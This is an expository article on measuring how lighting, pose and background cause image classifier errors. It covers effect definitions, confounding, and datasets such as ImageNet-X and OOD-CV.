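# Separating the effects of lighting, pose and background on vision model errors

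## Scene factors and what it means for one of them to cause an error

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names the object in it, choosing from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. Many of their mistakes are associated with properties of the scene that have nothing to do with what the object is, such as poor lighting, an unusual pose (a chair on its side) or an unusual background (a boat in a car park). Engineers want to know which of these properties matters most because the remedies differ. For example, adding a lamp fixes poor lighting but doesn't help with an unusual pose.

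Every picture combines lighting, pose and background, and the classifier receives only the pixels they jointly produce. Saying that the lighting caused an error therefore means comparing the picture with another, possibly hypothetical picture in which only the lighting differs.

### From scene to image

What arrives at one pixel of a camera depends on which surface point lies along that pixel's line of sight, how that point reflects light, and how much light falls on it. A renderer, the program behind computer graphics, runs this process forwards: it takes a description of a scene and computes the picture. Written as a function R, it is

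x = R(shape, texture, pose, camera, light, background)

where x is the image, a grid of colour values. Shape is the object's geometry, usually a mesh of small triangles, and texture is the colour pattern on its surface. Pose is the object's position and orientation. The camera entry covers viewpoint, distance and lens, and the light entry covers the direction, strength and colour of the lamps. Alcorn, Li and colleagues, in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), used almost exactly this list when they tested classifiers on rendered vehicles in odd positions. They described pose with six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation, and applied these to the mesh while every other input stayed fixed.

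The listed factors overlap. Turning a cup by 30 degrees and moving the camera 30 degrees around it in the opposite direction bring the same side of the cup into view. But moving the camera changes the background and leaves the lamp shining on the same part of the cup, whereas turning the cup keeps the background and moves a different part of the cup into the light. Researchers studying "viewpoint" therefore have to specify whether they moved the object or the camera.

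The meaning of "lighting" varies just as much. In *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, Soatto (2011) writes image formation as I = h(g, ξ, ν) + n, where ξ is the scene (shape and reflectance), g is changes that can in principle be undone, such as a shift of viewpoint, ν is changes that destroy information, such as one object hiding another, and n is noise. In the simplest version of the model, a change of illumination only rescales the brightness values and keeps their order. That version leaves out cast shadows and glossy highlights, which depend on the object's form and pose as well as on the lamp. A study that darkens a finished photograph therefore changes something different from a study that moves a lamp, though both report an effect of lighting.

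We also cannot recover the inputs of R from a picture alone, because a dark surface under a strong lamp and a pale surface under a weak one can produce the same pixels. Soatto argues more generally that a single image is not enough to separate the nuisances from the scene, which is why so much of the experimental work sets the inputs of R directly.

### Scores, accuracy and the decision margin

For each class on its list the classifier computes a score, which the literature calls a logit. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

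p(c | x) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(i)

Here z(c) is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Many networks in this field have 1,000 classes because they were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, and its accuracy on a set of images is the share it classifies correctly.

Accuracy registers only whether the right class came first. The decision margin also registers by how much:

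m(x) = z(correct class) − highest z among all other classes

Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) used the margin in *MAPS* to study how 20 networks respond to nine properties of rendered scenes. They preferred it to the raw score of the correct class because it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and because changes that raise or lower all scores equally don't affect it. Suppose a network shown a school bus gives "school bus" a score of 9 and the runner-up, "snowplow", a score of 6. If dimmer light lowers both scores by 2, the raw score drops but the margin stays at 3, and the decision is unaffected. If the scores instead become 5 and 4.5, the answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change, but the margin has shrunk to 0.5 and a slight tilt of the bus may now be enough to cause an error.

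We can use the margin to define what it means for a factor to cause a particular error. Suppose the classifier misreads an image x, so that m(x) is below zero. To test one factor, we set it to a reference level, keep every other input to R fixed, and render the scene again. If the margin is now positive, that factor caused the error relative to that reference level. The choice of reference level matters because dim light may be the cause relative to daylight but not relative to candlelight. Several factors may pass this test for the same image, or none may pass it alone, and how to divide the error among factors in those cases is a separate problem.

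Margins are hard to compare across models because different networks' scores can be on different scales. Galella and colleagues had to rescale the margins for every pairing of network and object before comparing the results. Accuracy has the same meaning for every network and object, so the definitions of an effect below use accuracy.

### Nuisance and evidence

*Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) defines a nuisance as an unknown factor that is not of interest but affects the data. Which factors are of interest depends on the task. A robot needs to know a cup's pose to grasp it, but the pose is a nuisance to a program that has to name the cup. In naming tasks, a nuisance is any property of the scene or camera that can change without changing the correct label.

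The background is a nuisance by that test, because a dolphin on the moon is still a dolphin. But the test concerns only what determines the label, and in ordinary photographs the background also helps to predict it, since dolphins mostly appear in water. A factor is evidence about the label whenever P(label | factor) differs from P(label), the label's overall frequency. A factor can be both a nuisance and evidence, and backgrounds usually are.

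Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much backgrounds reveal about an object's class. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, removed the objects, and trained networks on what was left. These networks classified complete pictures correctly about 40 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. In a separate analysis, networks trained on complete pictures got roughly 35 percent of the test images right in their original form but wrong when the object was placed on a random background.

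If models use backgrounds as evidence, removing the background should lower accuracy where it matches the object and raise accuracy where it misleads. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compared accuracy on whole photographs with accuracy on crops that an automatic detector had drawn around the objects. For SigLIP2, a model that matches pictures to text, cropping lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1 to 77.2 percent. For ConvNeXt, a conventional classifier, cropping raised accuracy from 25.7 to 39.3 percent on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and places, and from 10.4 to 30.0 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers had misclassified.

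The direction of the results fits, but cropping changes more than the background. It also makes the object larger in the frame, and it sometimes selects the wrong region. A plain crop of the middle of each picture, with no detector, brought ConvNeXt to 37.5 percent on ObjectNet, which is most of the gain. On ImageNet-A the same crop added only 3.4 points, so finding the object did matter there. SigLIP2's largest loss, 17 points on a set of ImageNet classes with especially typical surroundings, is hard to interpret because Janouskova and colleagues trace the poor results on that set largely to crops that missed the object.

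The scene also influences newer models that answer questions about images. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four of these models, including GPT-5, 50 questions of the form "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" They then kept the images and the correct answers but changed the object in each question to one that didn't suit the scene, such as a vehicle that was present at a baseball field, or a sheep in a meadow that held only a cow. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and invented objects, fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60. Li and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the mismatch between object and scene, reasoning that the images were identical. This slightly overstates the case, because the object in question also changed, and a vehicle behind a ballpark may be smaller or more hidden than a bat. Such differences are a less likely explanation for reports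 of absent objects, so those errors are better evidence that the surroundings influence the answer.

Any single number for "the effect of the background" depends on both the original background and its replacement. Replacing a lake with a grey wall removes context that helps the model, while replacing it with a motorway also adds evidence for a wrong answer. The same is true to a lesser extent of lighting and pose, since some kinds of object appear mostly at night or mostly upright.

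### One factor at a time, and three sizes for its effect

The most direct experiment starts from a canonical setting, a reference scene that usually shows an upright, well-lit object, and changes one factor while holding the others fixed. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) did this with 2,700 digital objects, varying position, pose, size, lighting colour and background. The canonical value of each factor was the one that dominated the training images, an arbitrary choice that they kept fixed throughout. For every model, they reported the gap between its accuracy on canonical scenes and its accuracy on scenes with one factor changed.

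This design needs only 429 images per object, with 101 values for each of the four numerical factors and 25 backgrounds. A full grid of combinations would need 146,410, even with only 11 values per numerical factor and 10 backgrounds. Ibrahim and colleagues also rendered images that vary pairs of factors and a random sample of the full grid, but the single-factor gaps come from the images that vary one factor at a time. Those images don't show how much a factor matters when the rest of the scene is not canonical.

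Suppose, for example, that a classifier has the following accuracies on the same set of objects under two light levels and two poses.

| Pose | Bright light | Dim light | Points lost to dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Tilted | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 |

Let A(u, v) be the accuracy when the factor under study has level u and all the others have the setting v. Let u₀ and v₀ be the canonical values, and let u₁ be the changed level, here dim light. The accuracy lost at the setting v is

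D(v) = A(u₀, v) − A(u₁, v)

and the table's last column lists it for both poses. Three definitions of the effect differ only in what they do with that column:

canonical gap = D(v₀)

average effect = Σ q(v) · D(v)

worst-case effect = max D(v)

The canonical gap is the loss at the canonical setting, 0.90 − 0.80, or 10 points. The average effect weights the loss at each setting by q(v), the frequency of that setting. If upright and tilted objects are equally common, it is half of 10 plus half of 20, or 15 points. The worst-case effect is the largest loss at any setting, 20 points. Dim light causes a larger loss when the object is tilted, so the two factors interact. Without an interaction, all three numbers would be equal. (Losses are positive here, but Ibrahim and colleagues' tables list gaps as negative.)

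Each of the three figures suits a different decision, so none of them is the true effect of dim light. If a warehouse's machinery always stands parcels upright in front of the camera, a manager thinking of buying lamps can expect them to raise accuracy by 10 points. On a sorting line where half the parcels arrive tipped over, the expected gain is 15 points, or 150 fewer errors per thousand parcels. An inspector who has to approve the system without knowing how the parcels will lie needs the figure of 20, because dim light can't lower accuracy by more than that under any mixture of the two poses. The inspector should also distinguish this worst-case effect from the worst accuracy. The classifier is right only 40 percent of the time in the bottom right cell, because the tilt lowers accuracy as well as the dim light.

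Statisticians long ago faced the same choice in experiments on people and crops. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, show that the usual definitions of a factor's main effect are all weighted averages of its effects at the separate levels of the other factor, differing only in their weights. Weights of (1, 0) give the effect at the baseline level, which is the canonical gap. Equal weights give the textbook main effect. In their example, a pilot study for a programme that will give one third of the population the second level of the other factor, they recommend weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If a third of the objects in the table are tilted, these weights give an effect of 13.3 points for dim light. In general, the effect is 10 points plus 0.1 points for each percent of objects that are tilted.

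Zhao and Ding also describe how the coefficient for lighting depends on the coding of the factors, which has misled many analysts. If analysts fit a regression with both factors and their product to the four cells, and code each factor as 0 or 1 with the canonical level as 0, the coefficient for dim light is −0.10. If they code the levels as −1 and +1 instead, and double the coefficient as is conventional, it is −0.15. The data and the fit are the same in both cases, and many papers would report either number as the "main effect of lighting".

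Vision researchers who use a renderer have one advantage over the field experimenters for whom Zhao and Ding write. A person in a trial receives only one combination of treatments, and the outcomes under the others remain unknown, so the experimenter relies on random assignment. A renderer can put the same object into all four cells. Someone who only collects dim and bright photographs has neither random assignment nor the same object in every cell, and so risks confounding, which here means blaming lighting for errors caused by something that tends to accompany it.

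### Averaging over a whole range of nuisances

Two levels of light make a tidy table, but real nuisances vary continuously and in many dimensions. In 2016 Fawzi and Frossard, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, gave a general definition of average robustness for this case. Let θ describe one particular disturbance, for instance a certain rotation or a patch that covers part of the picture, and let T(θ, x) be the image x after that disturbance. The experimenter chooses a probability distribution p(θ) that makes some disturbances more likely than others. The robustness of the classifier at one image is the probability it gives to the correct label, averaged over the disturbances:

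μ(x) = E over θ of p(correct label | T(θ, x))

and its global robustness is the average of that quantity over images:

ρ = E over x of μ(x)

Both lie between 0 and 1. In practice, one draws N disturbances for each of M images, runs the classifier on all the disturbed images and takes the mean.

The value of ρ depends heavily on the distribution p(θ). One small network for reading handwritten digits had a ρ of 0.90 under mild geometric distortions, 0.76 under medium ones and 0.30 under severe ones, so a report of "robustness 0.90" is close to meaningless without the distribution. Ordinary test accuracy is not a substitute for ρ either. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, cut that network's test error from 1.26 to 0.88 percent but left its robustness to mild distortions at 0.90.

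Fawzi and Frossard tested four networks of the time on ImageNet under small local warps of the picture, and the networks scored between 0.62 and 0.68. They used 200 images with 100 warps each, and gave a theorem that bounds the error of the estimate. One form of the theorem requires M ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2t² images to keep the error within t with probability 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, 200 images therefore guarantee an error below about 0.10. That is wider than the spread among the four networks, although the typical error will be smaller. For distributions that are the same for every image, they state a weaker requirement that replaces M with NM, where N is the number of warps per image. This cannot be right when there are few images. Suppose a classifier is always correct on half of all images and always wrong on the rest. The true value is 0.5, but a single image gives an estimate of 0 or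 1 however many warps are applied to it.

The measure ρ also describes how well a classifier performs under the disturbance, not how much the disturbance changes its performance. A classifier that does poorly on undisturbed images will have a low ρ even if the disturbance does nothing. The average effect of the disturbance is the classifier's average confidence in the correct label on undisturbed images minus ρ.

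The choice of distribution depends partly on a judgement about the conditions in which the classifier will work. Soatto argues that there is no point in requiring invariance to illuminations that will never occur, and that a system does better to handle the common ones and accept mistakes on the rare ones. This argument supports using averages, but it is weaker where someone may create the rare conditions on purpose. An average can also hide failures. In Fawzi and Frossard's experiments with digits, the most robust network scored 0.96 under mild distortions, but a search through the same distortions still found a handwritten 2, quite legible to a person, that the network read as a 7, an 8 or a 3.

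Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto backgrounds from the object's own class and onto backgrounds from random classes. Accuracy differed between the two by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained on nine broad classes. Yet for 87.5 percent of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

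That last figure comes from choosing the worst background separately for each object, which is a harsher test than choosing one bad background for all of them. With backgrounds taken from pictures of insects, the most effective single background led a network to answer "insect" for 52 percent of the non-insect objects. The share rose to about 67 percent when each object could have its own insect background. The worst-case effect in the four-cell table is the milder kind, because each cell holds the accuracy over all the objects and the maximum is taken afterwards. Averages over objects can also hide changes in both directions. The 10-point drop in accuracy under dim light among 100 upright objects may be ten new errors, or fourteen new errors and four objects that the classifier now gets right.

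Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses chest X-rays, with the patient's age and sex as the nuisances. A generative model produces 16 versions of each X-ray, one for every combination of two sexes and eight ages, and keeps the patient's other characteristics fixed. The classifier detects fluid around the lungs. Its loss, a penalty that grows as the probability it assigns to the right answer shrinks, was 0.44 on the original images. The loss averaged 0.59 over all the versions, 1.00 over the worst half of each image's versions, and 1.85 at the single worst version, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.16 for the right answer. These numbers assume that the generator alters only age and sex, and Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues ask users to validate the generator before trusting the results.

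## Reading factor effects from labelled photographs

Researchers who can't render or restage a scene can still use existing photographs. Annotators record the factors in each picture, and the researchers then compare a classifier's error rate on, for example, the dark pictures with its error rate on the rest. The pictures are real, and the same annotations can be used to test any classifier. But the rest of the scene isn't held fixed, so other factors may confound the comparison.

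### ImageNet-X

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to test classifiers. The annotators saw each picture beside three prototypes of its class, because it is hard to tell from a single picture what is unusual about it. The prototypes were the pictures that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had classified correctly with the highest confidence.

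One trained annotator labelled each picture, ticking every factor on a list of sixteen that set it apart from the prototypes. The list includes pose, background, brighter or darker light, colour, pattern, texture, shape, size in the frame, several kinds of obstruction, and "subcategory", which covers cases such as a minivan among cars. The annotator also described the difference in a few words. The form's example is a cow standing in the sea, with ticks for pose, background, colour and other factors, and the description "cow in water at the beach".

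The ticks alone do little to separate the factors, because annotators ticked pose for 39,862 pictures and background for 35,467. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore chose one "top factor" per picture. They used a language model to turn the annotator's description and the names of the ticked factors into vectors, then picked the factor whose vector was closest to the description's. Pose was the top factor for 15,031 pictures and background for 14,743. "Darker" was the top factor for only 123, and "brighter" for 45. Choosing a top factor changes only the label, so a photograph whose top factor is pose will usually have an unfamiliar background too.

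For each model and factor they then computed an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with this top factor) / (1 − accuracy on all pictures)

By Bayes' rule, this equals P(factor | error) / P(factor), the factor's share of the misclassified pictures divided by its share of all pictures. A ratio of 2 means the factor is twice as common among the errors as in the whole set. For a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network, the ratios for texture, obstruction and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11. The model was 84 percent accurate, so it misclassified 16 percent of all pictures and about a third of the pictures with each of these factors.

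The 2,200 models in the study closely resembled one another. Of the 209 compared, most did poorly on unusual subcategories, textures and shapes, and on pictures in which other objects blocked or accompanied the labelled one. They did comparatively well where the main difference was pose, background, colour or pattern. Models trained on more data were more accurate on every factor, but training methods designed for robustness brought no significant improvement.

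Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 repeatedly with different strengths of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures. Colour jitter, which changes brightness, contrast and colour, lowered the error ratios for colour and brightness but raised the ratio for pose. Random cropping improved results for pose and partial views but worsened them for subcategory. Blurring improved results for texture but worsened them for pose. They call these side effects spill-over to unrelated factors.

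The training runs differed only in the augmentation and the random seed, so the augmentation caused the changes in the ratios. It is less clear whether it made the networks worse at unusual poses. The error ratios, weighted by group size, always average to 1, so when one falls, at least one other must rise. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 percent of the pictures in every group, and jitter halves the error rate in the colour group, which holds about 13 percent of the pictures with a top factor. The overall error rate falls to 18.7 percent. The ratio for pose then rises from 1 to 1.07, although absolute error rates would show that the network still misclassifies 20 percent of the pictures with unusual poses.

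The results for lighting also rest on very few pictures. A model with a 16 percent error rate should misclassify about seven of the 45 "brighter" pictures, but by chance it could easily misclassify four or eleven, giving ratios of about 0.6 or 1.5. The findings for dark pictures are inconsistent. "Darker" is among the factors that the 209 models handle well, but it is overrepresented among the errors of both ViT and ResNet-50.

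Splitting the groups further makes chance findings more likely. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also report ratios within 17 broad classes, such as dogs, vessels and furniture. Sixteen factors in 17 classes give 272 comparisons, and about 14 of these would be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if no factor had an effect. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, addresses the same problem. Its documentation calls for confidence intervals on every subgroup and tests that adjust for the number of subgroups.

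### Why a high error ratio need not indicate a cause

Even a precise ratio measures only an association. The factors in ImageNet-X are correlated with object class. Pictures of dogs vary more than average in pose and background and less in colour and pattern. Pictures of "commodities" (clothing and household goods) vary more than average in colour and pattern and less in pose, and commodities are also among the three broad classes on which ViT is least accurate. The mixture of classes will therefore tend to raise the ratios for colour and pattern and lower the ratio for pose, even if none of these factors affects the model.

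Comparing pictures within one broad class removes part of this distortion and changes the results. Obstruction is associated with ViT's errors on vessels and snakes but not on commodities, where style, darkness and texture matter more. However, only 80 pictures in the whole set have "blocked by another object" as their top factor, an average of fewer than five per broad class.

The prototypes create a different problem because they are the pictures that ResNet-50 classified most confidently. On average, 115 more accurate models also classified them correctly 99.4 percent of the time. A picture that closely resembles its prototypes is therefore likely to be easy for models in general, so the method builds in some association between differing from the prototypes and being misclassified. This doesn't determine which factors will have the highest ratios, but it does mean that an "unusual" picture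 here is one unlike those ResNet-50 recognises most confidently, and it may show a very ordinary scene.

The ratio also lacks a neutral reference group. Very few pictures have no factor ticked, so a ratio of 1 describes the average picture, which already differs from the prototypes in pose and background. A ratio below 1 for pose means that pictures filed under pose are easier than this average, but we can't conclude from it that a change of pose is harmless. Many of the changes are also mild. For example, a dog facing left counts as a difference in pose.

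The labels used to score the models can also be wrong. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with a corrected set and found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors for which the models were least accurate. They mention this as a possible explanation of the models' weaknesses.

More recent work shows how many pictures this could affect. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the ImageNet validation set from scratch and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures showed objects from several ImageNet classes. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. A model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong, and the error would be attributed to the presence of other objects. Another photograph shows a sidewinder,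 a North American snake, labelled as a Saharan viper that looks almost the same. A model that correctly answers "sidewinder" would be marked wrong, and an annotator comparing the snake with real Saharan vipers might well tick "subcategory".

With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 percent for models trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and by 5 to 6 percent for multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures. The ImageNet-trained models presumably gained little because they had learned the patterns in ImageNet's original labels, including the mistakes. Error ratios computed with the old labels would be especially unreliable for the multimodal models.

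### Confounding and comparison within groups

The four accuracies used earlier for dim light and tilted objects show how large the distortion from confounding can be. Suppose someone collects 1,000 bright and 1,000 dim photographs. Objects are tilted in 20 percent of the bright ones and 80 percent of the dim ones, perhaps because the dim pictures come from cluttered storerooms. With the accuracies unchanged, the classifier gets these numbers right:

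| Light | Upright | Tilted | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 720 of 800 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| Dim | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

Dim light appears to lower accuracy by 36 points, but its average effect is 15 points if both poses are equally common where the classifier will be used. The other 21 points arise because the dim photographs contain more tilted objects.

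Confounding can make an effect appear reversed, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If 90 percent of the dim photographs showed upright objects and 90 percent of the bright ones showed tilted objects, accuracy would be 76 percent in dim light and 63 percent in bright light. Dim light would then seem to improve accuracy, though it lowers it in both poses.

In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained a detector, a program that finds and names objects, on photographs from all the weather conditions in their data. They measured it by average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects and false alarms. The detector scored 53.0 in fog, 47.0 in snow and 36.1 in rain, but only 32.3 in clear weather. The clear scenes contained smaller objects and more objects of difficult types, which the researchers think probably contributed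 to the result. Comparing objects of the same type and size across the weather conditions would test this explanation.

Comparing within groups in this way is called stratification. For the photographs above, it means finding the loss from dim light separately for each pose, then combining the two losses into the average effect as before. An equivalent method weights each photograph by q(pose) / P(pose | light), where q(pose) is the frequency of the pose where the classifier will be used. If the two poses are equally frequent there, a dim upright photograph counts as 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 photographs and a dim tilted one as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The weighted accuracies are 75 percent in bright light and 60 percent in dim light, the same loss of 15 points.

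Pfohl, Harris and colleagues recommend this kind of weighting for comparing a model's performance across groups of people (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025). They show that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently on two groups whose members differ in ways that matter for the prediction. A raw gap is therefore weak evidence that the model handles one group badly, whether the groups are of people or photographs.

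Stratification needs data in every cell. If only 1 percent of the dim photographs showed upright objects, ten pictures out of 1,000 would determine half of the adjusted result for dim light. If there were none, an analyst could not compute the loss from dim light for upright objects. The analyst could assume it equals the loss for tilted objects, but in this example that would give 20 points instead of the true 10. Collecting more photographs from the same storerooms would help only if some of them showed upright objects.

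The method also corrects only for recorded factors. If the dim photographs tend to show objects from farther away and nobody recorded the distance, both within-pose losses include the effect of distance, and weighting by pose cannot remove it. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) gives a construction in which the apparent direction of an effect reverses each time the analysis includes another factor. Such cases are contrived, but they show that adjusting a result does not always bring it closer to the truth.

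Analysts should not adjust for everything they can record. In dim light a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects. If we want to know how dim light affects a classifier in practice, the blur is part of the effect, and comparing only equally blurred photographs would remove that part.

Selection also biases these comparisons. People tend to delete dark photographs in which they can't recognise anything, so the dark ones that remain in a collection are easier to recognise than dark scenes in general. Weighting by pose can't replace the missing photographs. Pfohl and colleagues show that under selection bias, both raw and adjusted comparisons may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

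Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, studied whether darkness and fog affect the detection of some pedestrians more than others. Their dataset had annotations of lighting and skin tone for about 50,000 people, but they considered it impossible to disentangle the confounding factors in such images, so they added experiments in a driving simulator. "Impossible" is a fair description for factors that the annotators didn't record, but it is too strong for the recorded factors if all their combinations occur in the dataset.

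When some factors were not recorded, an analyst can adjust for an embedding, a long vector that a neural network computes from the whole photograph. To estimate the effect of lighting this way, the embedding must keep the confounders and leave out the lighting. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) explains why an ordinary embedding goes wrong when the factor under study is itself visible. The embedding of a dim photograph also encodes that the photograph is dim. Adjusting for it means comparing dim and bright photographs with similar embeddings, and hardly any such pairs exist. A model that predicts errors from the embedding will also absorb part of the effect of the lighting, which biases the estimate.

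### Choosing photographs that are unusual in one respect

Researchers can select photographs in which only one factor is unusual, instead of correcting for confounders afterwards. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) did this in *OOD-CV* for ten kinds of object, including cars, boats, chairs and sofas. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The team searched the internet for combinations such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", then discarded every picture with more than one unusual factor. They sorted the rest by shape, pose, texture, context (meaning the surroundings) and weather. For shape and pose, they also split an existing dataset so that the shapes and poses in the test pictures never appeared in training.

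The test set had 2,632 pictures, and at least two further annotators checked each annotation. Three annotators also removed training pictures that looked too much like the unusual test pictures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, enlarged the collection with results from the Chinese search engine Baidu and added a sixth factor, occlusion. ResNet-50 classified 85.2 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly in the first version and 83.9 percent in the second. The table lists how many points lower its accuracy was for each unusual factor.

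| Unusual factor | Points lost, first version | Points lost, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Texture | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Pose | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Shape | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Weather | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| Occlusion | not tested | 25.4 |

Context was the least harmful factor in the first version, but in the second only occlusion was more harmful. Based on its low figure, the first version suggested that the classifier relies little on context. In both versions, though, the classifier saw only a crop around the object, which removes much of the surroundings. The detector in the first version received whole pictures and lost 37 points under unusual context. Cropping may therefore explain part of this difference between classification and detection.

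The reversal between versions has several possible causes, since the pictures, the ordinary test set, the training settings and the mix of objects all changed. Sofas and dining tables fell from 27 percent of the context pictures in the first version to 10 percent in the second, while buses rose from 1 percent to 18 percent. If some of these objects are harder to recognise than others, the loss attributed to context will change even if context has the same effect on each kind of object.

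The same problem affects comparisons within one version. The first version's weather pictures include no chairs, dining tables or sofas, because such pictures are hard to find. In the second version, aeroplanes make up 3 percent of the ordinary pictures but 20 percent of those with unusual weather, so the 12.4-point loss in unusual weather combines the effect of weather with the difference between aeroplanes and other objects. Computing the loss separately for each kind of object would correct this for most kinds, but the result for sofas would be very uncertain because there are only 12 in unusual weather.

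How well the selection isolates a factor also depends on what the annotators look for. They can discard a snowy picture of an oddly shaped car, but snow itself alters the lighting, whitens the background and covers part of the car's paint. The list has no entry for lighting, image quality or object size, so these can vary unnoticed. The snowy and ordinary pictures also show different cars. Selection removes the most obvious confounding, so these comparisons are more informative than the ImageNet-X ratios, but they don't show the same scene with only one factor changed.

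Occlusion in the second version is the exception, because Zhao and colleagues created it by editing the pictures. They pasted animals, plants and people over 40 to 60 percent of each object and parts of the background. Confounding is less of a concern here because they deliberately changed one factor. The 25.4-point loss from occlusion is still hard to compare with the other results, since the pasted images can look unnatural and about half of the object is hidden.

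OOD-CV reports absolute accuracies, which help with the question about augmentation that the error ratios left open. In the first version, AugMix, a method that blends training pictures with distorted copies of themselves, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 69.2 to 75.2 percent for unusual weather and from 76.2 to 82.1 percent for unusual texture. Accuracy for unusual poses went from 73.8 to 73.3 percent in the first version and from 76.1 to 76.2 percent in the second. AugMix isn't the same as colour jitter, but it also alters appearance, and here it left performance on unusual poses almost unchanged. A ratio would have made that performance look worse in the first version.

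Both versions also include pictures in which two factors are unusual. In the first version, unusual pose and context together lowered the classifier's score by 24.5 points, while the separate losses add up to 17.9. In the second, the figures were 40.4 and 26.6. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the factors amplify each other. But the pictures with two unusual factors are again different photographs of different objects, so some of the extra loss may come from the choice of pictures.

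### Letting models do the annotation

Human annotation is slow. Labelling the first version of OOD-CV took about 15 minutes per picture. Recent work therefore uses models that relate pictures to text. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, an earlier model of the same kind as SigLIP2, to assign each picture a value for every factor on a list written by people. A search program then looks for combinations of values with high error rates.

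CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually make differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose it marks some photographs of upright objects as dim, and only 60 percent of those really are dim, while 95 percent of the unmarked ones really are bright. If the tested classifier's errors don't depend on CLIP's mistakes, the equations of Gannamaneni and colleagues reduce to

observed gap = true gap × (0.60 + 0.95 − 1)

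and the 10-point loss for upright objects shrinks to 5.5 points. One can reverse the calculation after checking a small sample of CLIP's labels by hand, and Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 pictures per attribute.

A test of the correction used 202,599 celebrity portraits that already had human annotations. The model had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it failed on 69 percent of the women wearing hats. The error rate estimated with CLIP's labels was 38 percent, which the correction raised to 61 percent. For people with hats and no beard, the correction overestimated the error rate, giving 69 percent when the true figure was 51. In many of the errors the model chose the category "artifact", probably for the hat, so here too some of the failures may come from ambiguity about the correct label.

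The correction assumes that the tested model is equally likely to fail whether or not CLIP has labelled the picture correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true, and lighting and pose are likely exceptions. CLIP labels pedestrians less reliably when they are poorly lit, in complex poses or partly hidden, and these conditions are also difficult for other vision models. If CLIP labels dim pictures as "bright" and the tested model gets those same pictures wrong, the errors are counted in the "bright" group, and the corrected figure will still understate the effect of dim light.

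Other systems automate more of the process. *HiBug2* (2025) generates the list of attributes itself before searching for groups with high error rates, which saves work but increases the number of comparisons and so the risk of chance findings. *VISLIX* (2025) also asks a language model to explain the errors. It supplies descriptions of a detector's false alarms and missed objects and requests keywords for "the most primary reason of these errors", but it includes no descriptions of pictures the detector handled correctly. If most of the failures happened at night, the language model may name darkness as the reason, even if most of the successes happened at night too.

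## Controlling one factor in real photographs

Photographs that happen to differ in lighting or background may differ in other ways too. To prevent this, researchers can restage a scene with one factor changed and photograph it again, or edit an existing photograph. Restaging takes time for every picture, but the result shows real light on real objects. Editing is faster, but the software may alter more than the researcher intended.

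### Toys on a turntable

iLab-20M is a collection of more than 20 million photographs of toy vehicles, which Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015) described in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* Each toy stood on a round plate that turned in steps of 45 degrees, giving eight rotations. Eleven webcams on an arch photographed it from different heights. Four lamps at the corners of the table gave four lighting conditions, and all the lamps together gave a fifth. With three focus settings, this made 11 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 photographs of each toy on each background. The backgrounds were printed satellite pictures at the toys' scale of 1:160, so that boats could sit on water and cars on roads.

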